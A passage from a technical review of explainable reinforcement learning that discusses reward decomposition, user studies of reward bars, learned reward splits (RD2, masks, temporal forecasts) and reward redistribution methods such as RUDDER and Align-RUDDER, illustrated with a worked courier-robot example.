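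Reward bars significantly improved people's judgements in both games (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pac-Man). Without bars, seeing decisive moments rather than random ones significantly improved judgements only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). With bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. Decisive moments did seem to help when an agent's preferences were close, based on the percentages of correct judgements for two such agents.

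| What people saw | Driving agent that preferred speed | Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18 | 12 |
| Decisive moments | 26 | 30 |
| Random moments with bars | 44 | 20 |
| Decisive moments with bars | 55 | 31 |

Septon and colleagues report no significance tests for these two agents, and the uncertainty ranges for the driving agent's two conditions with bars overlap. For the Pac-Man agent, adding the bars to decisive moments made almost no difference.

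The bars had an advantage in this task because participants had to rank the parts of the reward, and the bars displayed a value for each part. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they also based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. Participants with bars saw still images, while those without them watched short videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

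### Adding a video of the other choice

Reward bars show amounts of reward but not what would happen on the road. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) added short videos of the driving agent's second-best action. The program has the agent take that action once, then follow its policy for seven more steps. Viewers see the real and the alternative car side by side.

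In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types. The table shows the percentage of an agent's preferences that participants identified correctly.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of decisive moments only | 31 | – |
| Videos of the alternative | 42 | 40 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 |
| Videos and bars | 64 | 63 |

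The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001). The first study is stronger evidence because everyone in the second saw the combination last, after practising. Amitai and colleagues describe the separate explanations as better than guessing, which is true if people could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in Septon and colleagues' studies. But if they could only choose between two reward parts, guessing would score 50%.

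Combining explanations worked better in the driving task than in the tank game, possibly because there was less to read. Driving participants saw a short video and six bars, three for each of two actions, while tank-game participants with both explanations saw 24 bars and several rows of saliency maps. Even so, 26 of the 49 people in the second driving study ranked the combination last, and one of them called it too confusing.

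Huber et al. (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested a method that alters the picture on the screen until the agent would choose a different action. It works on agents that are already trained, whereas reward decomposition has to be part of the agent's design. Their participants scored on average only 10% lower than participants who saw reward bars in Septon and colleagues' study. But the two studies asked different people different questions, so we can't tell from these scores which method is better.

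### Amounts without names

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method that splits the expected reward by time instead of by type, listing how much reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people tried to identify the agents' goals from four kinds of explanation. With four goals to choose from, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

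With the reward forecasts, people identified the agent's goal correctly 34.9% of the time. Most of this gain came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified in 50.5% of cases because only its forecasts included negative rewards. For the other three goals, the average was about 30%. A forecast of +1 could mean a dot or a ghost. The reward bars in the earlier studies had labels such as "change lane", which may have helped people as much as the numbers did.

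A video of the agent in a similar situation during training worked best, scoring 53.0%, compared with 28.7% for a sentence describing the next action and 22.5% for a saliency map. People who were "very confident" about an answer based on the next-action description were right only 20.8% of the time.

### Understanding, satisfaction and faithfulness

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings of an explanation are not enough because they record people's opinions, not what the explanation helps them do. The driving studies support this. In Amitai and colleagues' first study, people who saw only the summary had the lowest accuracy but gave it the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, though ratings did not differ significantly between groups. Towers and colleagues found no correlation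 between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how often they were right.

Tests of understanding and prediction are more informative, but they measure different abilities. After seeing reward bars, Anderson and colleagues' participants could describe the agent better but did not predict its moves any better. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people can sometimes guess an agent's next move easily, and that asking them for its goal is pointless if the explanation already reveals it.

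None of these tests can establish that reward bars are faithful to the agent's true decision-making. Septon and colleagues state that they are, but their studies did not test this. Suppose participants had instead seen a chart of the rewards used in training: 8 for speed, 5 for lane changes and 1 for the right-hand lane. They would probably have scored even higher, because the chart contains the answers, but it would not have shown them anything about what the network had learned.

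A better reason to think the bars were faithful is that the agents used these same values to choose their actions. But the values may have been poor forecasts, especially for Septon and colleagues' agents, which learned with HRA, the rule that failed in Cliffworld. An engineer can check the forecasts without participants by running the trained agent many times and comparing the average reward from each part with the bar for that part. In the tank game, this check could have exposed the paranoia, because the agent would have damaged its friends much less than its bars predicted.

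## Reward decomposition in larger agents and where the reward has no obvious parts

Engineers can also find out why training has gone wrong by comparing an agent's forecasts with the rewards it collects. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) at Sony AI did this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They extended reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, including simulated robots whose actions are continuous motor commands.

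### A critic with several outputs

Their recipe changes three things in an existing actor-critic algorithm. The critic has one output for each part of the reward instead of a single output for the total. Each output learns by the algorithm's usual rule, but only from its own part. Before training the actor, the program adds the outputs up again, multiplying each by a weight w that the designer can set:

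Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i Q_i(s, a)

MacGlashan and colleagues applied reward decomposition to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives the actor a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. They treated the bonus as one more part of the reward. The new agent at first performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC and needed two corrections.

SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate. Suppose one critic values a courier's delivery at 9.0 and towing at −0.6, and the other values them at 8.5 and −0.3. The totals are 8.4 and 8.2. Taking the lower number for each part gives 8.5 − 0.6 = 7.9, which is lower than either critic's total. MacGlashan and colleagues instead take all the parts from the critic with the lower total.

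The other correction keeps the parts from disrupting each other's training, since they share most of a network. In a task with a simulated robot called Ant, episodes rarely ended in failure, so the critic predicted failures badly and its errors destabilized training. The correction uses a method called CAGrad, which gives a part's update less weight when it is large and conflicts with the others.

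With both corrections, the agent slightly outperformed SAC across eight simulated control tasks, but it trained more slowly. On a task in which a two-legged robot crosses obstacles, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, the decomposed version ran 142, and the version with CAGrad ran 26.

### How much a part influences the action

A part can have a large value without affecting the agent's choice, for example if it adds 50 to every action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define a part's influence as the distance between the best action and the action that would be best without that part. Calculating this exactly would require training another agent for each part, so they measure how much removing the part changes the direction in which the critic pushes the actor:

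I_i = λ ‖∇Q − ∇(Q − w_i Q_i)‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. The other parts cancel, leaving λ|w_i| ‖∇Q_i‖, the steepness of part i at the chosen action.

This shortcut can give a different result from the original definition. Suppose the courier chooses its speed x, and its value has two parts, −(x − 8)² for punctuality and −3(x − 4)² for safety. The best speed is 5, where the slopes are +6 and −6, so the shortcut gives both parts the same influence. Removing the punctuality part would lower the best speed by 1, to 4, and removing the safety part would raise it by 3, to 8, so safety has three times as much influence under the original definition. With only two parts, the slopes are always equal and opposite when the actor has found the best action and that action is not at a limit of its range.

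The measure still gave plausible results in tasks with more parts. On one obstacle course, the reward for moving forward dominated the robot's decisions except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it later got stuck. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training. This agrees with the warning by Juozapaitis and colleagues that shaping rewards dominated their agents' explanations.

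### Three faults in the design

The first fault was in the Lunar Lander agent's inputs. Its forecasts mostly matched the rewards it collected, but the forecast for the landing bonus stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator gives this bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs don't change in the meantime, so the agent can't predict how soon the bonus will arrive.

MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving. They trained new predictors on 2,000 recorded flights and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the true return rose from 0.521 to 0.996. These results show that the missing input caused the bad forecasts, but not that the agent would land better with it.

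The critic also predicted positive returns from crashing, although crashing can only lose points. The error was clearest when the researchers cut the agent's memory of past steps from 1,000,000 to 20,000. They capped the learning target at zero and penalized positive predictions, which made the predictions easier to interpret but did not change the agent's performance.

The third fault slowed the two-legged robot's learning. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the critic predicted almost no forward movement. The robot had learned that standing still was safe. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made significantly more early progress.

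The unmodified agents eventually learned both tasks, so these cases show that the reward's parts can help locate a fault, but not that engineers would have failed without them.

### What changing the weights can show

Since the weights are separate from the learned values, a designer can change them without retraining the critic. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026) use this in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*. They estimated the value of every player's actions from recordings of 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. Each value combines three tactical features, with weights set by hand:

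- the value of a shot (1.0)
- the danger of losing the ball outside the attacking third without having taken a shot (−0.5)
- having the ball in the attacking third (0.2)

In one situation, the best move for a player without the ball was backward and to the right. When the researchers raised the third weight to 1.0, the best move became forward and to the right. They warn that this is a sensitivity analysis of fixed estimates, not a new estimate of value under a different policy. The estimates assume that players keep playing as they did in the recorded matches, but a team that cared more about the attacking third might play differently.

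Reweighting old estimates can favour the wrong action, as the courier example shows. Suppose the robot has learned to charge after every order, and the charging fee then rises from 1 to 6. The reweighted value of waiting for an order is −6 + 9 − 0.4 = 2.6. A retrained robot would stop charging, which makes waiting worth 3.0. If a cleaning job paid 2.8, the reweighted estimates would favour cleaning, but the retrained robot would wait. MacGlashan and colleagues list the same limitation for their critic.

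The football study offers limited evidence that its model's values are correct. An earlier model rated running forward as the best move for players without the ball in 99.21% of situations, while the new model rated no direction best in more than 17.63%. Ide and colleagues point out that the two models differ in several ways and that more varied ratings don't prove tactical quality. Choosing at random among the nine possible moves would be more varied still, with each move chosen about 11% of the time. Over a season, a team's average value was only weakly correlated with the quality of the chances it created (0.29 across 20 teams).

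### One reward, several explanations

In all these systems, people had already written the reward as a sum of parts. If only the total is available, a program has to find the parts, but many different sets of parts add up to the same total.

For example, the courier's reward for a trip is 10 if it delivers and −4 if it fails. The usual split treats these as delivery pay and a towing cost. The same rewards could also be split so that every trip costs 4 and a delivery earns 14, or so that every trip earns 10 and a failure costs 14. The table shows the differences between charging and going at once under each split.

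| Split | Charging fee | Paid on every trip | Paid for delivery | Paid for failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery earns 10, failure costs 4 | −1 | – | +4 | +1.6 | +4.6 |
| Every trip costs 4, delivery earns 14 | −1 | 0 | +5.6 | – | +4.6 |
| Every trip earns 10, failure costs 14 | −1 | 0 | – | +5.6 | +4.6 |

All three splits add up to the same reward at every step, so the robot learns the same total values and makes the same choices. But according to the second split it charges to earn more from deliveries, and according to the third it charges to avoid failures. Recording more trips can't show which explanation is right. Choosing a split requires information beyond the total reward, such as the contract that says what the customer pays for.

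### RD2: parts that depend on different things

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proposes splitting the reward into parts that each depend on as little of the state as possible and on different aspects of it. In its test game, Monster-Treasure, the agent earns 2 for finding treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. Splitting this reward into two equal halves is a poor choice by this standard, because each half depends on both the monster and the treasure. Putting the whole reward in one part and zero in the other is also poor, because the second part contains no information.

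To find better parts, a neural network turns the state into a set of features. For each part, it also produces a mask, which multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 to set how much of it gets through. A smaller network predicts that part of the reward from the masked features and the action. Training simultaneously pushes the predictions to add up to the observed reward, each mask to let little through, and the masks to differ from each other.

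Lin and colleagues compared the method's results with the true parts of the reward in Monster-Treasure. Although the program learned only from the total reward, one mask selected the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the other selected the positions of the agent and the monster. When the agent found treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total reward was 0, and the program predicted parts of 1.92 and −1.84.

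This is a good result, although the program received the objects' coordinates as separate inputs, which made them easier to tell apart. Even here, the rule doesn't determine a unique split. Both parts already depend on the agent's position, so adding some function of that position to one part and subtracting it from the other requires no extra information. The rule also doesn't distinguish between the courier's second and third splits, because both have one part that depends on how the trip ended and one that depends only on whether it ended.

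Atari games are harder because the input is a picture. In Up'n Down, the agent earns 3 for hitting a flag and 2 for jumping on a car, and the two reward parts mostly separated these events. In one frame with a flag, the parts were 0.13 and 2.85. The separation was less clean in Gopher, where the player protects carrots. When the agent caught the gopher for a reward of 0.8, the part for filling holes received 0.21 and the part for gophers received 0.61. These figures come from a few selected frames and don't show how often the split is right.

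Agents trained on the learned parts also needed less experience than two other methods, including Rainbow, a strong Atari agent. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *RD2* (2020), one reviewer was sceptical of the large margin and called the choice of games unusual, but raised the paper's score after the researchers replied. The same reviewer objected that the method ignores how the environment changes from step to step. Another asked how to choose the number of parts, which the designer has to set in advance.

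### The state features behind each part

A bar for "gopher" doesn't show what in the picture made the agent expect that reward. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined an ordinary decomposed agent and found that its forecast of the reward for filling holes depended on the scoreboard, even though the score is an effect of the reward rather than a cause.

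Their method also learns a mask for each part. The features that pass through the masks should be enough to predict the reward, include little else, and overlap as little as possible. To discourage the network from using the scoreboard, the program blends each picture with one without a score and trains the network to produce nearly the same features for both.

The method has two versions:

- **R-Mask** finds features that predict the reward, and it can learn the parts from the total alone. The agent's Q-networks still receive the full state.
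- **Q-Mask** starts from known parts and gives each Q-network only the masked features.

This difference affects how faithful the explanations are. If the courier's network responds to the warehouse lamp, R-Mask could leave the lamp out because it doesn't affect the reward, and the explanation would miss the true reason. With Q-Mask, a feature that the mask removes completely can't influence the choice.

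Lu and colleagues tested R-Mask by giving the trained agent only the masked features and counting how often it still preferred the same action. It did so in 84.6% of cases in Gopher but only 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the pressure to keep the masks small and separate, the figures were 79.9% in Gopher and 88.2% in Ms. Pac-Man. In Ms. Pac-Man, that pressure seems to have removed information that the agent was using.

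Q-Mask had a different problem there. Its masks let through only about 0.03% of the signal, and the agent scored 19.8, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask. Q-Mask did better in Monster-Treasure, where the researchers knew the correct masks. Its average error score was 0.51, compared with 1.91 for R-Mask, and a score below 1 counts as effective. So neither version was reliable in both simple and complex games.

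R-Mask's predictions in Monster-Treasure also show that the split is not unique. In one state, moving right should earn 2 for the treasure and moving up should earn nothing. R-Mask predicted these totals almost exactly, at 1.998 and 0.017, but for both actions the treasure part was about 0.29 too high and the monster part was about 0.29 too low.

An offset like this cancels out if the episode lasts equally long after either action. But if one action ends the episode ten steps sooner, an offset of 0.29 at every step lowers its treasure value by 2.9 and raises its monster value by 2.9, before discounting. A reward difference explanation would then list two large reasons that have nothing to do with treasure or monsters.

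### A language model rewrites the reward code

Engineers usually have the code that calculates the reward, even if it returns only the total. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to rewrite this code so that it returns the reward in named parts, unlike the masks, which have no names. If the new code crashes, a second copy of the model suggests a correction and the first tries again.

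The system explains a controller that keeps the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels. To explain an action, it simulates what happens next and records each part of the reward over time. In one example, the second tank's level was far from its target, and the controller corrected that first, then reduced the errors in both tanks. This method works on an agent that is already trained, but it needs a simulator. It also can't reveal errors in the critic's predictions, because it shows the reward the policy would receive, not the reward the critic predicted.

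The rewriting was an easy test for the language model because the controller's reward was already a sum of three terms, one for each tank's error and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. Kim and colleagues measured how well the system matched 90 questions to the right kind of explanation (97.5% with a few examples in the prompt) and how reliably it wrote alternative control policies. They don't report testing whether the reward parts add up to the original reward.

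Such a test could simply run the old and new code on the same recorded steps and compare the totals. It would catch a missing term or a wrong sign. But all three ways of splitting the courier's reward would pass, so a person would still have to judge whether the parts make sense.

### Splitting the reward by time

Step-by-step reward forecasts, like those that people saw in the Ms. Pac-Man study, don't require the reward to have named parts. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) have the agent's network predict, for each action, the reward at each of the next N steps and the combined reward from all later steps. These predictions add up to the action's Q-value.

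In one example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down (coins) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

A split by kind would show that the coins, at 3.52, are worth more than the chest, at 3.26. The split by time shows that this is only because the coins arrive sooner, since both routes give a reward of 4 before discounting.

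The target for the network's first output is the reward that the agent has just received. The target for each later output is the discounted forecast for one step earlier, made from the next state. When Towers and colleagues instead trained only the sum of the outputs, the network did not learn the correct reward for each step, because many combinations of outputs have the same sum. But the agent observes when each reward arrives, so its experience determines how to split the reward by time, though not by kind.

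Existing deep Q-networks for three Atari games served as teachers, so the new agents did not have to train from scratch. Each new agent learned first from its teacher's recorded games and then by playing. With 25 separate steps, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. The change therefore did not visibly lower the scores, but these figures come from one training run per game, and the gains may be due to the extra training. Training ran about 10% more slowly, partly because the teacher also had to process each step.

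The forecasts can be used to answer three questions, one of which is what rewards the agent expects and when. In Space Invaders, the agent expected to hit an alien every eight or nine steps. When each reward is 0 or 1, the forecast is also the agent's estimate of the probability of getting a reward of 1, so it shows how confident the agent is.

The second question is which parts of the picture matter for a particular reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the forecast for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the forecast for 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks.

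The third is the difference an action makes. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent predicted an earlier reward from firing immediately than from waiting, but the two forecasts were the same after that. The agent probably expected to fire a moment later anyway.

All these answers describe the retrained agent. Its Q-values were close but not identical to those of the original agent that taught it, so its forecasts may not explain a choice the original agent made.

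## Reward redistribution: RUDDER and the delayed score in Atari Bowling

Forecasts of when each reward will arrive explain little if the whole reward arrives at the end. In the Atari game Bowling, the player steers a ball towards the pins but gets no points until the turn ends, more than 200 frames after it began. An agent learning the game has to work out which of its earlier actions earned the points, a problem known as credit assignment. Reward redistribution addresses this by moving the late reward to earlier steps.

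Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues developed the method in *RUDDER* (2018) to make agents learn faster. Hochreiter later presented it as a form of explanation in *XAI and Strategy Extraction via Reward Redistribution*, at a 2020 workshop on explainable AI. Dinu and Hofmarcher developed this idea in a 2022 book chapter with the same title.

Late rewards slow down both of the usual ways of learning Q-values. Q-learning corrects each estimate using the next one, so information about a late reward travels backwards one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates such methods need can grow exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo learning instead averages the complete returns that followed each action. But those returns also depend on everything that happened after the action, so they vary widely and the agent needs many episodes for a reliable average.

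### Moving the reward without changing the goal

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The best policies are those with the highest expected return, so they are the same in both processes.

Reward redistribution meets a stricter condition, which is that it can change when rewards arrive within an episode but not their total. Suppose the courier robot receives its whole return at the end of its trip. A charged robot then gets 9 if it delivers and −5 if it fails, while an uncharged one gets 10 or −4. Any procedure that spreads these amounts over earlier steps is a redistribution, as long as each trip's total stays the same.

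The guarantee holds only for undiscounted returns. With discounting, a reward counts for more if it arrives earlier, so a redistribution that moves rewards earlier for some actions but not others could change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues studied, is a special case of redistribution if the potential is 0 at the start and end of the episode. But shaping adds new rewards and leaves the delayed reward in place, so the agent may still learn very slowly.

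### The ideal reward for a step

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after any action, the rewards still to come add up to zero on average. The agent then doesn't need to predict future rewards and can learn how good an action is by averaging the immediate rewards it gets for that action.

Their central result is that a redistribution that looks back only one step is optimal exactly when the expected reward for each step is the difference between two consecutive Q-values:

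E[R_(t+1)] = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_(t−1), a_(t−1))

These are the Q-values of the original process under the policy that produced the episodes. Because the whole reward in that process comes at the end, each earlier Q-value equals the average of the Q-values that can follow it, so the differences between consecutive Q-values average zero. Adding up the differences over an episode cancels every Q-value except the last, which is the expected final reward.

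For the courier, suppose the robot charges on half of its trips and goes at once on the other half. The arrival of an order counts as the first step. A trip on which the robot charges gets these rewards:

| Step | Expected return after the step | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| The robot charges | 7.6 | +2.3 |
| The robot delivers | 9 | +1.4 |
| Or the robot fails | −5 | −12.6 |

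The rewards add up to 9 for a delivery and −5 for a failure. After charging, the expected remaining reward is 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.1 × 12.6 = 0. If the robot goes at once, it gets −2.3 for that choice and then +7 or −7. It only has to compare +2.3 with −2.3 to learn to charge. An actor-critic agent would also compute an error δ of 2.3 for charging, since both values measure how much better the action is than the robot's average choice.

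The largest number in the table by magnitude, −12.6, is for a step where the robot made no decision. The trip was hard and the robot failed. Someone who uses the largest redistributed rewards to find an agent's most important decisions may therefore find luck instead. Charging also gets +2.3 on a trip that fails, because its reward depends only on the return that was predictable at the time. That reward doesn't show whether, in hindsight, charging made a difference on this trip.

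The ideal reward also depends on the previous step, so in general the new process is no longer a Markov decision process. Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a broader class, the sequence-Markov decision process, in which rewards may depend on the past but the next state still depends only on the current state and action.

### Credit depends on what the agent usually does

The Q-values in the formula, and therefore the credits, depend on the policy. If the courier robot charges on 90% of its trips, an order is worth 0.9 × 7.6 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 7.14 when it arrives, so charging raises the expected return by only 0.46. If the robot always charges, the order is already worth 7.6 when it arrives, and charging adds nothing to the expected return.

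| Share of trips with charging | The order arrives | Charge | Go at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| 90% | 7.14 | +0.46 | −4.14 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 0 | no data |

The environment is the same in all three rows, and charging is always worth 4.6 more than going at once. The gap between the two credits also stays at 4.6 as long as the data contain both actions. But the credit for charging shrinks as the robot charges more often, and it falls to zero once the robot always charges. An engineer who read only the redistributed rewards of the fully trained robot might conclude that charging doesn't matter.

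A credit of 2.3 therefore means charging was 2.3 better than what the robot usually did in the recorded episodes. To interpret it, people need to know which episodes those were. In the Atari experiments, RUDDER learned from a buffer of up to 128 stored sequences and preferred those with unusual returns or large prediction errors. Its credits described a mixture of past behaviour that may have differed from the agent's current policy.

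### Predicting the return with an LSTM

Nobody knows the exact Q-values in a game such as Bowling, so RUDDER estimates the differences between them. It trains a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and can store information from earlier steps. After each step, the network makes a prediction g_t of the whole episode's return. The redistributed reward is the change in the prediction:

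R_(t+1) = g_t − g_(t−1)

If the network predicts 5.0 when an order arrives, 7.0 after charging and 8.5 on delivery, the rewards are 5.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The actual return is 9, so RUDDER adds a correction of 0.5 at the end to keep the total the same. An error shared by two consecutive predictions cancels out, so if the first two predictions were both too high by 3, charging would still get 2.0.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two methods that trace the final prediction back through the network to each input. They prefer differences because these two methods use information from later in the episode, which can make the rewards vary more.

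An LSTM can predict the return perfectly and still credit the wrong step. In a Markov decision process with one final reward, the last state has to contain everything that affects that reward. When the courier arrives, its state records both the charging and the delivery, which is enough to predict a return of 9. The network could rely on this state alone, crediting the whole 9 to the delivery and nothing to the charging, the action that mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away".

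To solve this, RUDDER gives the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of the full states. The battery's change from empty to full appears only once, when the robot charges, so the network has to store it to predict the return later. Training the network to predict the return at every step also makes it more likely to store such events early. In the Atari experiments, however, the network received the current picture as well as the change from the previous one, so it could still use later evidence of earlier actions.

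The network also gives credit to any event that changes its prediction, whether or not the event affects the return. If the warehouse lamp tends to come on before easy trips, the prediction rises when the lamp comes on, and that step gets a positive reward. Some later methods use causal models to prevent this.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, object that RUDDER concentrates on predicting the return and pays little attention to dividing it among the steps. Their method cuts each episode in two at a random point and trains a network to give the two parts rewards that add up to the return. As in RUDDER, each step's reward is a difference, here the reward for the part of the episode up to and including that step minus the reward for the part that ends just before it.

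### Three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of an existing approach:

- **Grid World:** the agent can try to defuse a bomb, which pays off only at the end of the episode and only half of the time, or run away for small immediate rewards. This is hard for methods that pass information back step by step.
- **The Choice:** only the agent's first action matters, and random events then add to or subtract from the final reward. This is hard for Monte Carlo learning.
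- **Trace-Back:** moving up and then right costs 50 at once but earns 150 at the end, while anything else earns 50 at once. This is hard for potential-based shaping.

RUDDER learned significantly faster than the other methods on all three tasks, and its advantage grew with the delay. On Trace-Back with a delay of 20 steps, it needed about 1,050 episodes on average, compared with about 35,900 for the best shaping method and about 187,000 for a version of Q-learning that passes each correction back over many steps. The researchers built the tasks around the other methods' weaknesses, so the results show that redistribution can overcome these weaknesses, but not how often they matter in practice.

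### Fifty-two Atari games

As a broader test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular actor-critic algorithm, and compared the combination with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. Both used the same settings and special exploration strategy, so redistribution was the main difference between them. Each agent trained on 200 million frames, and the researchers repeated every run three times.

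RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 of the 52 games and had the higher final score on 29. Neither result is strong evidence of a general advantage. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 20 would occur about 13% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time.

The researchers then picked out four games in which a high score depends on learning from delayed rewards and less on extensive exploration. The gains there were much larger:

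| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RUDDER | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | +241% |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | +197% |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | +195% |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | +65% |

One would expect this pattern if redistribution helps with delays, although the researchers don't say whether they chose the games before they saw the scores. In some other games RUDDER did much worse than PPO alone, with a final score 77% lower in Gopher and 53% lower in Hero.

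Arjona-Medina and colleagues traced most of the failures to the LSTM. It learned slowly in Breakout, gave credit to irrelevant steps in Hero and adapted too closely to the first levels of Qbert. In Double Dunk, later states explained away the important actions. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time. The LSTM also has trouble with very long sequences, and misplaced rewards can disturb the agent's learning.

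### The Bowling picture

Arjona-Medina and colleagues present a picture of one turn in Bowling to show that the credits make sense. RUDDER assigns some of the reward to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins, and more when the ball hits them. A similar picture for Venture, in which the player collects treasure, shows reward for entering a room with treasure and increasing reward as the player approaches the treasure. The researchers also report that in Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded surfacing to refill the submarine's oxygen.

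These credits are plausible, since steering affects where a ball goes. But the pictures show selected episodes, and the researchers describe them as a visual confirmation. The researchers don't report a test of whether the credited actions were the ones that affected the score. One such test would restart the game from the same frame many times, with and without the steering action, and compare the difference in average score with the credit.

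Even accurate credits would not show how the trained agent chooses its actions, because PPO's actor selects them without the LSTM. During training, the actor learned from a mixture of the original and redistributed rewards. The redistributed rewards had more weight when the LSTM predicted well, and none if its error reached a fifth of the maximum.

The LSTM's credits are also hard to interpret as a strategy. Dinu and Hofmarcher explain that its predictions often change only slightly between steps, because it has difficulty learning sharp jumps. People would have to inspect many episodes to find the sub-tasks that the episodes share.

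### Align-RUDDER

Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, replaced the LSTM with a technique that biologists use to compare proteins. Related proteins share certain stretches of their sequences, and lining the sequences up makes these stretches visible. In the same way, successful episodes of a task may share important events. The method needs only a few demonstrations, whereas an LSTM needs many examples. It has five steps:

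1. It groups similar changes between consecutive states into events, such as gaining an item, and turns each demonstration into a sequence of events.
2. It sets the score for matching two events. Matching an event with itself scores 1/p, where p is the event's share of all events in the demonstrations, so rare events count for more. Matching different events usually scores slightly below zero.
3. It lines up the demonstrations so that the total score is as high as possible.
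4. It builds a profile that records which events are typical at each position.
5. It compares a new episode with the profile after every step. The reward for a step is proportional to the change in the score, and a correction at the end keeps the total return the same.

Patil and colleagues compared the credits with a known answer in a simple task where the agent must pick up a key and then open a chest. They counted an important event as detected if its reward was above the episode's average. After training on two, five or ten episodes, Align-RUDDER detected 96% of these events on average and the LSTM detected 46%. This is direct evidence that the credits were in the right places, though being above average is an easy criterion to meet.

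Patil and colleagues also tested the method in Minecraft, where the task was to mine a diamond. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to get stone, make a stone pickaxe to get iron, and make an iron pickaxe to get the diamond. They aligned the ten shortest successful demonstrations by human players, using 19 kinds of events. Positions in the alignment with high rewards became sub-goals, and a separate sub-agent learned to reach each one, first by imitating people and then by practising.

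The resulting agent mined a diamond in 0.1% of its attempts. According to Patil and colleagues, no earlier method that learned its own sub-goals had mined one. The rate is low because the agent must complete 31 sub-tasks in a row. If every sub-task had the same chance of success, that chance would need to be about 80% for the agent to succeed in 0.1% of attempts. At 50%, it would succeed about once in two billion attempts.

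People can read the aligned events directly as a strategy. Dinu and Hofmarcher point out that the Minecraft strategy leaves out dirt, which players pick up by accident while digging. It also leaves out torches, because most of the experts dug in near darkness. These findings describe the human players and, to some extent, the trained agent, because its sub-agents start out in the order of the alignment. The agent's main controller can depart from that order, however. Dinu and Hofmarcher propose explaining other agents by aligning their own episodes.

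If every demonstration shows the courier charging, the ideal redistribution gives this habit a credit of 0, but Align-RUDDER rewards it because all the demonstrations share it. With three equally common events (order, charging and delivery), each would get 3 of the total return of 9. Align-RUDDER would also credit a useless event, such as switching on the warehouse lamp, if all the demonstrators happened to do it, because the alignment includes no failed trips to compare with.

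Patil and colleagues say the alignment also works poorly if there are many more than about 20 kinds of events, or if the grouping merges important events with others. It fails if the demonstrations follow different strategies and share no events, and the final correction then returns the whole reward to the end of the episode.

### Spreading the reward evenly

A redistribution can preserve the best policy without identifying which steps mattered. The simplest one divides each episode's return equally among its steps. A charged courier that delivers would get 3 each for the order, the charging and the delivery, while one that fails would get about −1.67 for each step. Every trip's total stays the same, so the best policy does too.

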